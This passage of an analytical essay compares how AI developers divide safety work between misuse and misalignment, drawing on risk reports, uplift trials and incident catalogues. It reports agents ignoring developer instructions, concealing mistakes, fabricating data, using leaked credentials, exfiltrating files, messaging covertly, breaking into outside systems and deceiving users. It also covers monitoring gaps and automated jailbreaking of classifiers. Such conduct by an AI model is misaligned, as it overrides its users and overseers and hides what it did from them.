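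Nearly all of this delay is due to concern about what models might do by themselves. Delay over misuse tends to come later, at release. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic have slowed some releases or given models to selected partners first. Limiting a finished model to vetted customers for a month reduces sales, while pausing training for a month also delays the next model. Neither company has published an estimate of what either kind of delay costs.

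Delay is also an ambiguous sign of effort. Anthropic didn't pause in August, and told Axios that its guardrails already prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause. If so, Anthropic avoided the delay by doing the work earlier. But it had also overlooked its own models' intrusions into real websites until OpenAI's troubles prompted a search, so it may equally have kept going because it was less aware of the problem.

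### Staff

Headcount would be a better measure of sustained effort than a pause, but companies rarely say how many people work on each risk. The clearest recent evidence about staffing is a dispute over whether one team still exists.

OpenAI's preparedness team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, which the company called streamlining before a stock market listing. According to Constantin's (2026) summary of the report, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with different people responsible for biological risk and cyber risk, and nobody appeared to have lost a job.

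The next day, an OpenAI spokesperson denied the Financial Times story, telling The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The company said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story.

In both accounts, specialists are in charge of separate subjects, but the accounts differ on whether those specialists still form a team. Whether they do matters for risks that cross subjects, such as an agent with hacking skills and a habit of cheating, because somebody has to look at both together. Neither account includes a headcount, so neither supports the claim that OpenAI cut its work on catastrophic risk.

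The same week, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had shifted resources towards safety. That shift could easily have happened alongside a reorganisation.

Even a full staff list for OpenAI's preparedness team would be little help in working out how effort is split between misuse and misalignment. Two of the team's three subjects are mainly about misuse, while much of OpenAI's alignment research happens in other teams. Severe monitoring alerts also go to safety, security and research staff at once, and a researcher on any team who stops work to investigate an agent is spending time on misalignment.

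### Research papers

Delaney, Guest and Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, reviewed safety research published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024. Their report, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, sorts 80 papers into nine approaches. Much of the research was on improving human feedback and on interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a model.

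The categories are methods rather than threats, so what looks like a strong tilt towards misalignment may include work that also reduces misuse. Better human feedback, for example, can teach a model both to be honest and to refuse to help a poisoner. The count is also more than two years old and predates the agent incidents of 2026.

Papers probably understate work on misuse for another reason. A company can publish a study of deceptive models without much danger, but a detailed account of how its weapons filters fail would help people get past them. Anthropic gives this as one of its reasons for redacting parts of its public safety plans.

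### Pages and tests in public reports

Anthropic's Risk Reports each cover both misuse and misalignment, so readers can compare their coverage directly from the contents pages. The February 2026 report has four sections on particular threats.

| Threat | Pages | Anthropic's overall rating of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by a model | 45 | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research | 5 | Very low |
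| Existing chemical and biological weapons | 17 | Very low but not negligible |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | 7 | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

Sabotage takes up 45 pages, almost twice the 24 pages of the two weapons sections combined. But the section on novel weapons is only seven pages long, even though it has the highest risk rating of the four, so page counts don't reflect how worried Anthropic was about each risk.

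A better explanation is that some arguments take longer to make. In February, the argument about novel weapons was based on what the model couldn't yet do, while the argument about sabotage needed several kinds of evidence.

The misalignment section of Anthropic's August report grew to at least 67 of 186 pages, while the two weapons threats now share a section. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) observes that Anthropic formalised its misalignment argument further than those about weapons or automated research. Anthropic also wrote a separate report in February on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and another in April, *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on that model's successor, Claude Mythos Preview.

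The documents covered so far put far more effort into misalignment, but a third kind of document changes the balance. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) is more than 140 pages long and describes people the company caught using Claude for malicious purposes between December 2025 and August 2026. About 40 pages cover influence operations, 37 hacking, 30 surveillance, 18 conventional weapons and 10 biological misuse.

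Most of that work therefore concerns harms for which Anthropic's safety framework has no threshold. The company's Risk Reports understate its effort because they leave out the investigators who track spyware vendors and state propagandists. Total page counts are also a poor measure of effort, because case studies and technical arguments take very different amounts of work to write.

Counting tests has a similar problem, because automation is making them much quicker to run. Anthropic pays outside testers for finding ways past its biological weapons classifiers, and in 2026 it built an automated system to do the same job. The testers and the system attacked three generations of classifiers with the same eight questions, which gives 24 comparisons. According to Anthropic, the system beat the best human attempt in 23 and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the human contests had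 taken weeks or months. The hours spent on misuse testing therefore fell sharply, even though the testing improved.

Outside scrutiny is also an unreliable measure of how much work each side received. Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed only the misalignment section of the August report, and they call their review "relatively lightweight".

### Stated goals

Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals with target dates. Its headings roughly separate misuse from misalignment. "Safeguards" covers dangerous use of the models, and "Alignment" covers harm that models cause autonomously. "Security" covers protecting the models from theft and tampering, which helps with both risks. A fourth heading, "Policy", covers proposals to governments.

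On 19 October 2026, the Roadmap had these goals:

| Heading | Goal | Target date |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Harden internal systems in many areas | 1 July 2027 |
| Safeguards | Investigate attacks with little or no human help | 1 January 2027 |
| Cross-cutting | Record and analyse all critical AI development work | 1 January 2027 |
| Policy | Propose how governments can support embedded outside evaluators | 15 December 2026 |
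| Policy | Propose ways to manage the pace of AI development | 15 January 2027 |
| Alignment | None at present | None |

Anthropic's Roadmap listed a goal under its alignment heading until that day. *Previous goals*, an archive of the Roadmap, shows that the company had planned to check its training data systematically against Claude's constitution by 1 October. It had also planned to make its alignment assessments more thorough and to test them on models that researchers had deliberately misaligned.

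Anthropic met much of its alignment goal. It reports alignment assessments for every model it assesses and now uses interpretability regularly. It tested its alignment arguments on misaligned models less extensively than it had intended. The check on training data found nothing that existing reviews had missed, so Anthropic stopped running it routinely. It then retired the goal while it considers which alignment goals would be most effective. For now, it promises only to keep its public constitution up to date.

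Anthropic finished its misuse goal of automating the search for jailbreaks almost three months early, but retired its alignment goal just after the deadline. One reason for the difference is surely that the jailbreak goal had a clear test for completion, which was to match or exceed what human testers had found. Nobody has an equally clear test for whether alignment arguments have been challenged thoroughly enough.

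The empty heading means that Anthropic currently has no public deadline for alignment work, not that the work has stopped. Anthropic says that such deadlines help get things done. The cross-cutting goal partly fills the gap, since it involves watching for suspicious conduct by both staff and AI systems.

The Roadmap also records one staffing decision. In May, Anthropic postponed a study of working under extreme security by more than four months so it could use the same resources to speed up ordinary security improvements. Both projects protect against thieves and misaligned models, so the decision doesn't show how Anthropic divides effort between misuse and misalignment.

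### Safeguards that were not running

A company can put a lot of work into a safeguard and then fail to turn it on. Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers were off on its contractor platforms for eleven months, and they were still off when the February report came out with 17 pages on existing weapons.

According to The Next Web's account of the August report, outside vendors chose the contractors, and many of them had no screening that would stop even the less skilled attackers Anthropic worries about. Until April 2026, such an attacker could probably have used the gap by getting a job testing the models for dangerous answers. Anthropic has now revised its February rating of the risk from very low to low.

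A second lapse occurred on the same platforms. In April, an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to use its models for work they had not been assigned. Anthropic closed off the access within 90 minutes of finding out, but it had been open for several weeks. For roughly two of those weeks, the contractors could use Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the classifiers that block biological weapons requests.

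None of this would have changed any measure of effort, because the classifiers existed, had a published cost, and had a team maintaining them. But they lacked coverage, meaning the share of a model's use to which a safeguard applies. Average coverage can also be misleading, because if filters run on 99 percent of traffic, a careful attacker will look for the other 1 percent.

OpenAI had the same kind of gap on the misalignment side. Before August, it focused its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest. It did not monitor some training and testing in which models used tools, including the July test that led to the break-in.

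### Outside scorecards

Several organisations grade AI companies on safety, though most don't separate misuse from misalignment. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index has a grade for "existential safety", which covers companies' plans for controlling systems smarter than people. No company scored above a D in the July 2025 edition. Resistance to misuse counts partly towards a different grade, for current harms, which also covers other things.

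AI Lab Watch comes closer to measuring how companies divide their effort. In 2025, its scorecard had one category for preventing misuse and another for preventing harm from scheming models. But it compared companies' practices with what Zach Stein-Perlman thought they should be doing. A company could therefore spend far more on scheming than on misuse and still score poorly on scheming, because the problem is harder or because his standard is higher. Scorecards are useful for finding neglected problems but much less useful for working out how much companies spent on each one.

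### The direction of change

Work on misalignment has clearly grown at both Anthropic and OpenAI since late 2025. In October 2025, Bowman and colleagues wrote that Anthropic's policy had so far taken effect mainly because of misuse. According to Anthropic's policy history, when the company launched Claude Opus 4.5 the next month, it committed to a sabotage report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. Anthropic has since made misalignment the longest section of its regular reports.

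OpenAI's change came later and took more computing power and time. The company has widened its monitoring and twice stopped training, which is harder to do for show than adding a section to a document.

Some of Anthropic's rules on misuse have become less strict. A model used to reach the threshold for novel weapons if it could "significantly help" a capable team. Since May 2026, it has to be able to replace scarce human experts. Anthropic says its models may already give such teams significant help but don't meet the new threshold. The company made the change to track the danger more closely, which is a reasonable aim. Mowshowitz accepts that the new wording describes a primary scenario but worries that it leaves out other ways a model could help.

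Effort on misuse has not necessarily fallen. Anthropic built better classifiers, automated its attacks on them and published a long report on malicious users during the same period. Misalignment has probably grown as a share of total effort at OpenAI, where the largest known new costs of 2026 were for monitoring and containing its own models. At Anthropic, the evidence is too mixed to tell whether that share has grown. For Google DeepMind and most other developers, the public record is mainly a set of thresholds, which don't show how much anyone spends on either risk.

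## What is known about the size of each risk

A company needs estimates of both risks to tell whether it divides its safety spending sensibly. Researchers can study misuse by running experiments with volunteers, and investigators can look for real attackers. Most of the evidence on misalignment comes from incidents inside AI companies, tests of models' behaviour, and the companies' own judgements.

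### Trials of help with biology

Anthropic ran an uplift trial before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. According to the model's system card, a technical report published with the release, participants using only the internet scored 25 percent on average, and those who also used the model scored 63 percent. The groups were small, and nobody had to carry out a plan. Anthropic decided that it could no longer rule out that the model had reached its weapons threshold, and applied stronger safeguards.

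*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) covers a wider range of work, all done at a computer. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. Another 47, with scientific backgrounds and some programming experience, did longer tasks, usually one each. People with access to models were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. Models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the participants weren't getting everything they could from the models. The main weakness is that only ten people answered most of the written questions, so one skilled user can shift the result a good deal.

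Results in a physical laboratory were much weaker. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with language models or with only the internet. Over eight weeks, they had 39 four-hour laboratory sessions to attempt five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four people with models (5.2 percent) completed the workflow, compared with five without (6.6 percent).

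The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, but no difference was statistically significant. In the cell culture task, for example, 68.8 percent succeeded with models and 55.3 percent without. In an analysis that pooled the tasks, success on a typical task was an estimated 1.4 times as likely with models. The plausible range was from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62 (a large help).

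This is the best-designed trial of the three. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and the Frontier Model Forum, which helped fund the work, had no authority over the design. The result is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn beginners into competent virologists. But so few people in either group finished that the trial can't rule out a moderate effect. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as this one had, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate from 6.6 percent.

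The laboratory and computer results are compatible if models mostly supply knowledge and beginners mostly lack practical skill. But both trials used models that are now well out of date. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an October 2026 reply in which Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic's biological safeguards are very strong because the company had seen "concerning results in bio uplift trials".

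### From a task to a completed attack

An attacker has to do more than the volunteers did. He must obtain materials, produce enough of the agent, spread it effectively and avoid arrest. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack has five stages and an unaided attacker has a 20 percent chance of completing each, independent of the others. His chance of completing the attack is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,100. If a model raises his chance to 80 percent on two of the stages, the overall chance becomes 0.8² × 0.2³, or about 1 in 200.

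That is a sixteenfold increase, but the attack would still almost certainly fail. Whether the increase matters depends on how many people try and on the stages the model can't help with. If an attacker can't complete one of those stages, help with the others doesn't make the attack more likely to succeed.

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, but its attempts to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax in the early 1990s apparently killed nobody. In 1995 it released sarin, a chemical weapon, on the Tokyo subway and killed 13 people. This record suggests that textbook knowledge is far from enough to produce a working weapon. But some of the cult's failures came from technical mistakes that a knowledgeable adviser might have caught, so the record is less reassuring about AI that could give such advice.

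Trials may overestimate or underestimate the risk. Volunteers work in an equipped laboratory and don't have to hide, which makes their job easier than a terrorist's. But they stop after eight weeks, while a determined attacker could continue for years and consult better models as they are released.

### Attackers that developers have found

The long case studies of malicious users in Anthropic's September 2026 threat report show that people try to misuse models. They can't show how often this happens, since according to Anthropic the cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it had found (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*).

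The biological cases are also ambiguous. In one, Anthropic's systems blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would make the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading the immune system. It would be odd for a terrorist to apply for a grant, because the application would reveal the plan to others. The New York Times, quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Says It Blocked Possible Efforts to Build Biological Weapons* (2026), reported that Anthropic couldn't determine whether the research in such cases was legitimate. The blocks therefore can't all be counted as attempted attacks, though each may have prevented a dangerous experiment.

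The gap in Anthropic's filters on its contractor platforms gives a rough upper limit on how common such attempts are. About 50,000 people had access, and the company's later search found no clearly concerning misuse. When no event occurs in *n* independent trials, a common rule of thumb puts the 95 percent upper limit on the rate at about 3/*n*. Here that is 3/50,000, or 6 people in 100,000. At that rate, a product with 100 million users could still have up to 6,000 would-be attackers. Contractors who rate models for a living may differ from the public, and the search may have missed some misuse.

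The evidence is firmer for hacking because attacks have succeeded. The operators in the 2025 espionage campaign used Claude to break into real organisations. But nobody has shown that AI-assisted hacking has caused thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so the estimate of catastrophic risk still involves extrapolation.

### What experts forecast

For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled forecasters. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3 percent. The median rose to 1.5 percent if models could match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test, but fell back to 0.4 percent if those models also had safeguards and screening of synthetic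 DNA orders was mandatory.

Taken at face value, the rise of 1.2 percentage points means at least 0.012 × 100,000 = 1,200 additional expected deaths a year. Most of the experts thought that models wouldn't reach that level until after 2030, but tests suggested that one model had already reached it by April 2025.

That error concerns the speed of AI progress, which most of these experts don't specialize in, so it needn't discredit their views on epidemics. The laboratory trial is a better reason to doubt their higher estimate, which they tied to performance on a written test. In the trial, novices using models that did very well on such tests still struggled with the laboratory work. The 1.5 percent figure was therefore probably too high for the models of 2025, though it may not be for later ones.

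Forecasts of harm from misalignment are less reliable. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues asked some AI researchers how likely advances in AI were to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and the median answer was 5 percent. They asked other researchers how likely this was to happen because of people's inability to control AI, and the median was 10 percent. The second outcome is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely, and the difference seems to come from the wording.

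### Six incidents at OpenAI

On 16 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six cases of misaligned behaviour, which Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe:

- An unreleased model in the Astra family added unauthorised instructions to the summaries it writes to continue a long task, including directions to ignore messages from developers. OpenAI found 27 affected summaries.
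- During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, models left themselves instructions to conceal mistakes and invent missing historical data.
- A model looking for a company's earnings figures searched the code-sharing site GitHub for leaked access keys and used one. It still couldn't find the figures, so it made them up.
- Models uploaded data and an image to public file-hosting sites, without asking the user, to get citations or search results.
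- Models used an internal software repository as a message board to exchange answers between training samples that OpenAI meant to keep separate.
- Agents working together passed a workbook to one another through public hosting sites, despite instructions to use only local files.

*“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all six incidents involved unreleased research models or training runs. The damage seems to have been small. In most cases, the models took forbidden shortcuts on ordinary tasks, which is weak evidence of any wish to harm people.

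The incidents are still evidence of how well oversight works. A model that writes instructions to itself can carry a bad habit from one part of a task to the next, even after the reason for it has gone. Several of the models also concealed what they had done, which reduces the chance that anyone corrects the habit. The earliest incident dates from the previous October. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, blamed both inadequate internal controls and models that improved faster than the company had expected.

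Six cases don't establish a rate, because the number found depends on how much OpenAI examined and how closely. Twenty-seven bad summaries would be alarming in a sample of a hundred, but much less so in a sample of a hundred million.

### How often models cheat

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* reports more than 100 solutions that METR judged to be cheating in its own tests of models' abilities, and there were probably further attempts that failed. This count shows that testers can find cheating repeatedly, but without the total number of attempts, it doesn't show how common cheating is.

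A measured rate could still be too low, because the model may have recognised the test. NIST, the US standards agency, similarly warns against treating its counts of agents cheating on benchmarks as a model's true rate. Its staff checked each reported case, but their search tool could have missed others.

Even an accurate rate of cheating would be little help in estimating the risk of catastrophe. A model that cheats openly and clumsily in 60 percent of tests may be less dangerous than one that cheats once in a million tasks but chooses a moment when it can do serious harm. A high rate mainly predicts frequent smaller failures.

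### Anthropic's ratings

Anthropic does attempt to rate the catastrophic risk itself. In its February 2026 report, it rated the risk of sabotage by a model as "very low but not negligible". In April, it rated the risk from Mythos Preview as very low but higher than for previous models. It had found the model willing to take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks, and earlier versions of the model had in rare cases actively covered up what they did. In August, Anthropic changed its overall rating for misalignment to "low".

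The change partly reflects Anthropic's doubt about its own argument. But the August report also defined the risk more narrowly than the February report did, which by itself should have lowered the rating.

None of these words has a number attached, so they are hard to compare with the ratings for misuse. In February, Anthropic rated the risk from novel weapons "low" with substantial uncertainty, and the rating for misalignment has since risen to "low" as well. Two risks that are both "low" could still differ by a factor of a hundred. In the February report's one rough calculation of relative size, Anthropic estimated that if sabotage by models made a later global catastrophe 50 percent more likely, the expected harm would be about half that of the catastrophe itself. But those catastrophes came from automated research, so the calculation doesn't help rank sabotage against weapons.

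The ratings also go out of date quickly. Mowshowitz notes that the August report covers Anthropic's models only up to 15 July and contains no estimate for future ones.

### What METR concluded

METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk was very low, partly because the public had used the model for weeks without a major incident. Public use is a reasonable check on harm to customers but a much weaker check on sabotage inside Anthropic, and OpenAI's incidents all involved models that no customer was using.

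By October, METR was more guarded. Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the misalignment risk from its July models low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the August report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would show it if the risk were higher. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

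Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments. The publication of such a critical review is mildly reassuring about the process.

If limited ability is the main reason the risk is low, the risk should rise as models improve, unless safeguards or alignment improve enough to compensate. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on much greater access to internal data, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

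### A history of attackers, but not of misaligned models

Neither misuse nor misalignment has a catastrophe on record at the scale the frameworks describe. For misuse, however, researchers can separately estimate most of the factors that determine the risk. Past attacks suggest how many people try and where they fail. Trials measure how much a model helps them, and paid testers show how often safeguards fail. Each estimate is uncertain, but an error in one doesn't usually affect the others.

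For misalignment, the first link is the chance that a model has a harmful disposition at all, and there is no historical frequency from which to estimate it. A good safety record doesn't help much either. If companies have used capable agents for 24 months without a catastrophe, and each month is an independent trial, the same logic as with the contractors rules out only a monthly chance of catastrophe above about 12 percent. Even that overstates the evidence, since the models of two years ago were much weaker than today's.

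Tests for misalignment are also less trustworthy than biological trials, because a capable model may behave differently when it knows it is being tested, which a virus cannot do. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of loss of control "nascent". She points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a system might try to undermine human control, and that training may have taught models only to do well on companies' alignment benchmarks.

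Estimates of misuse risk are more precise than estimates of misalignment risk, but this difference in evidence does not show which risk is larger. The risk from misalignment is uncertain enough that it could be negligible or very large.

### Whether small incidents predict large ones

Safety managers in industry have long argued about a similar problem. In 1931, Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, proposed that for every accident with a major injury there are 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. Preventing the small accidents also prevents the large one if they all have the same causes, but the causes can differ. Before an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005, the company had taken declining personal injury rates as a sign that the plant was safe. Those rates mostly measured slips and falls, which have little to do with explosions.

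Some AI incidents fit Heinrich's pattern. OpenAI's agents had used a software repository as a message board before other agents did the same in the July attack on Hugging Face. The smaller cases revealed the same behavior and the same gap in the isolation between agents, so fixing both could have prevented the attack. A developer can reasonably expect more break-ins of this kind if its agents keep cheating, sharing messages and searching for credentials.

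A model's deliberate attempt to take control of a company's systems might resemble the refinery explosion more. A model planning this would have a reason to behave well in minor matters so that people gave it more access. Mowshowitz makes this point about Anthropic's "context-dependent" misalignment, since the context that triggers it could be the model's belief that it has a lot to gain. Small incidents wouldn't reveal that, because they happen when there is little to gain. In its August report, Anthropic also lists as a limitation that abilities and propensities might change suddenly as models grow.

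After its models attacked real systems during hacking exercises, Anthropic concluded that the actions were misaligned but "remained within a narrow scope", because the models never stopped trying to solve the exercises. It used this narrow scope as evidence that the incidents weren't severe. Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. When researchers edited the record to make this clearer, the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still attacked.

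The narrow scope is evidence against a hidden plan. It is weaker evidence about how much damage a model could do, since the Hugging Face attackers were also trying to do well on a test. A model could cause a disaster without having an unusual goal if it tries to finish its task and gives too little weight to the damage it causes.

METR tries to measure how close incidents come to being more serious. Its catalogue lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions, and grades each by the level of oversight needed to stop or catch the agent. Twenty-five involve both overreach and deception. In five cases, the agent took steps that could have fooled even a user who looked more closely. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught all 44.

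Some incidents came close to the severity needed to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run without the company's knowledge or permission. METR thinks the agents it observed were far from able to keep one going against a serious effort to shut it down. Severity is more useful than a count of incidents for predicting catastrophe, because an increase in severity would be a warning even if there were fewer incidents. The catalogue began with METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so much of it describes models older than those in the July attack.

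### What incident databases miss

The number of incidents in such a catalogue also depends heavily on who reports them. Of the 44 incidents, 18 came from METR's own tests, 2 from companies that shared them anonymously, and 24 from public documents. Anthropic published 21 of those 24 and OpenAI the other 3, more likely because Anthropic writes longer system cards than because its models misbehave seven times as often. Adding the six September cases would triple OpenAI's public count without any change in how its models behave. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies didn't report or didn't catch.

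Another problem with general databases is that many sort incidents by intent, and an AI agent's intent is hard to judge. The MIT AI Incident Tracker, for example, labels each incident by whether a person or an AI system caused the harm and whether the harm was intentional. Applying those labels to an agent requires knowing why it acted, and usually only the developer has the transcripts that could show this. If a press report doesn't explain why a model broke a rule, the person labeling the incident may record deliberate rule-breaking as an accident.

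A developer can also change its explanation of an incident. According to a list of criticisms that Mowshowitz reproduces, Anthropic told Congress in a letter that its models' attacks on outsiders were best understood as resulting from a misconfiguration, "rather than evidence of misaligned goals". It later revised this explanation. A database that relied on the letter would have filed the attacks under human error, while one that relied on Anthropic's later analysis would have filed them under misalignment.

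Databases built from news coverage may also count things that aren't incidents. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses AI to summarise news articles and label them as incidents or hazards. One entry, *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), is about the publication of Anthropic's August report, so a company can add to the record of AI hazards by openly describing its risks.

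The reporting biases probably differ between the two risks. Companies have more reason to publicise misuse than misalignment, because a report about foreign spies or would-be poisoners shows the developer stopping a threat, while a report of misalignment shows a fault in its own product. But companies see only the misuse that passes through their own services, so their threat reports miss criminals who run open models on their own computers, unless the police catch them.

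How a company labels an event can also determine whether the public hears about it. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI handled the Hugging Face break-in as a conventional security incident and disclosed it the next day. It considered a separate episode, involving a wiki, another instance of misalignment it had already documented, and neither OpenAI nor the industry had a standard for reporting such instances. OpenAI's September framework sets deadlines of six business days for cases ready to disclose and twelve for those that need a minor investigation. If other developers don't adopt similar rules, following its own rules will make OpenAI look worse in the databases.

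## What would justify a particular split of effort

To decide how to divide its effort between misuse and misalignment, a company needs to know how much risk another month of work on each would remove, as well as how large each risk is. In the best split, an extra month of work on misuse would remove as much expected harm as an extra month on misalignment. If one would remove more, the company could lower its total risk by shifting effort to it. The larger risk therefore doesn't automatically deserve more effort, because further work on it may achieve little.

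### An invented example

Suppose a company has ten units of effort, and that spending *x* units on a risk leaves this much of it:

*r* · exp(−*x*/*k*)

Here *r* is the expected harm with no effort, and *k* is the amount of effort needed to cut the remaining risk to about 37 percent of what it was. Additional effort reduces risk at a rate of (*r*/*k*) · exp(−*x*/*k*). All the numbers that follow are invented.

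Let misuse have *r* = 4 and *k* = 5, and misalignment *r* = 2 and *k* = 10. At the start, a unit removes risk at a rate of 4/5 = 0.8 on misuse and 2/10 = 0.2 on misalignment. The company should therefore spend only on misuse until that rate has also fallen to 0.2, which takes about seven units. If misalignment gets *y* of the ten units, the rates are equal when

0.8 · exp(−(10 − *y*)/5) = 0.2 · exp(−*y*/10)

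This gives *y* = (2 − ln 4)/0.3, or about 2 units. If *r* for misalignment is 8 instead of 2, the same calculation gives 2/0.3, or about 6.7 units. This fourfold increase in *r* raises misalignment's share from a fifth to two thirds, and the uncertainty about misalignment is probably much wider than fourfold.

How quickly effort reduces a risk matters as much as the size of the risk. If misalignment had *r* = 8 but *k* = 40, it would get only about 2.7 units of effort, despite being twice as large a risk as misuse.

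A company that thinks *r* is equally likely to be 2 or 8 should plan for the average, 5, and give misalignment about 5.1 units. The table shows the total risk that each choice leaves.

| Units for misalignment | Risk left if *r* is 2 | Risk left if *r* is 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 2.4 | 7.3 |
| 5.1 | 2.7 | 6.3 |
| 6.7 | 3.1 | 6.2 |

The nearly even split is never best, but it comes within about 11 percent of the best result in both cases. Putting too little effort into misalignment when the risk is large adds more harm (about 1.2 units) than putting in too much when the risk is small (about 0.6).

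The right split also depends on the total budget. With 20 units and misalignment's *r* at 2, misalignment would get 8.7 units, or 44 percent, because the company would already have made the easiest gains on misuse. Some economists think the total should be far larger than it is. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, finds that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justified in most of the scenarios he considers, even with no weight given to future generations. His result depends on how effective the spending is. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) puts the figure at 10 percent of consumption or more, even if the danger is at the very low end of expert estimates. Neither work divides the money between misuse and misalignment.

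The curve assumes that returns fall smoothly. But a monitor that covers half of a company's systems may be much less than half as useful as one that covers them all, so a small budget spread evenly could achieve very little.

### Adding a measure that lowers both risks

Isolating agents, monitoring their actions and protecting the weights all reduce both risks. Suppose *z* units of such a shared measure multiply each remaining risk by exp(−*z*/12). Each unit then reduces either risk by less than a unit of the specialised measures, which have *k* values of 5 and 10, but it reduces both risks at once.

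If misalignment's *r* is 2, the best plan is now to put 5.1 units into misuse alone, 4.9 into the shared measure and none into misalignment alone, which lowers total remaining risk from 2.4 to 2.3. If *r* is 8, all ten units should go to the shared measure, which lowers the remaining risk from 6.2 to 5.2. More generally, a shared measure beats a balanced pair of specialised ones whenever its *k* is below the sum of theirs, which here is 5 + 10 = 15.

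The company no longer has to divide effort between misalignment and misuse, only decide how much to spend on the shared measure. In both cases it would employ nobody who worked only on misalignment, so an outsider counting staff might wrongly conclude that it was ignoring the risk.

This result holds only if the shared measure keeps working. In the July attack on Hugging Face, agents escaped through a service for downloading software, and a flaw like that also weakens the defence against thieves. Shared measures also act on what a model does, so they provide little evidence of what it would do when nobody can stop it.

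Work on one risk can also make the other worse, as when a more obedient model serves a harmful operator. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung treat the size of this effect as an empirical question and think alignment techniques could be worth using even if they always raised misuse risk. In the ten-unit example, the last unit of alignment work removes about 0.16 units of harm. If it also added 0.05 units of misuse harm, it would still reduce total harm by about 0.11, but the company should do somewhat less alignment work than it would without this side effect.

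### Misuse first

The essay *Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk* argues that the main danger is people deliberately using AI for evil, and that this danger will appear much earlier than accidental harm. In a reply on LessWrong, its author adds that systems short of AGI will be able to do real harm in the wrong hands well before full AGI can do so through misalignment.

Events have supported the view that misuse would come first, but not that misalignment would follow much later. In September 2025, Anthropic detected the espionage campaign that used Claude. Only ten months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face with no human attacker. A gap of months is a reason to install misuse safeguards promptly, but it does not justify neglecting misalignment for years.

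Supporters can add that researchers know how to measure misuse, and OpenAI's framework tracks a risk only if it is measurable. Measurement helps a company see when further work is no longer worthwhile, but it is a poor guide to which risk is larger. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) warns that numerical scores can hide uncertainty and give a false sense of precision, particularly when people use them to compare different kinds of risk or to allocate resources.

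Misuse also has known remedies. The essay describes long legal, practical and social experience of stopping people from harming each other with weapons. On the technical side, Ziosi and colleagues cite early findings that filtering the training data can leave a model robustly ignorant of complex scientific subjects, but fails to remove even simple tendencies such as toxicity. So it may be easier to remove knowledge an attacker needs than to remove an unwanted tendency.

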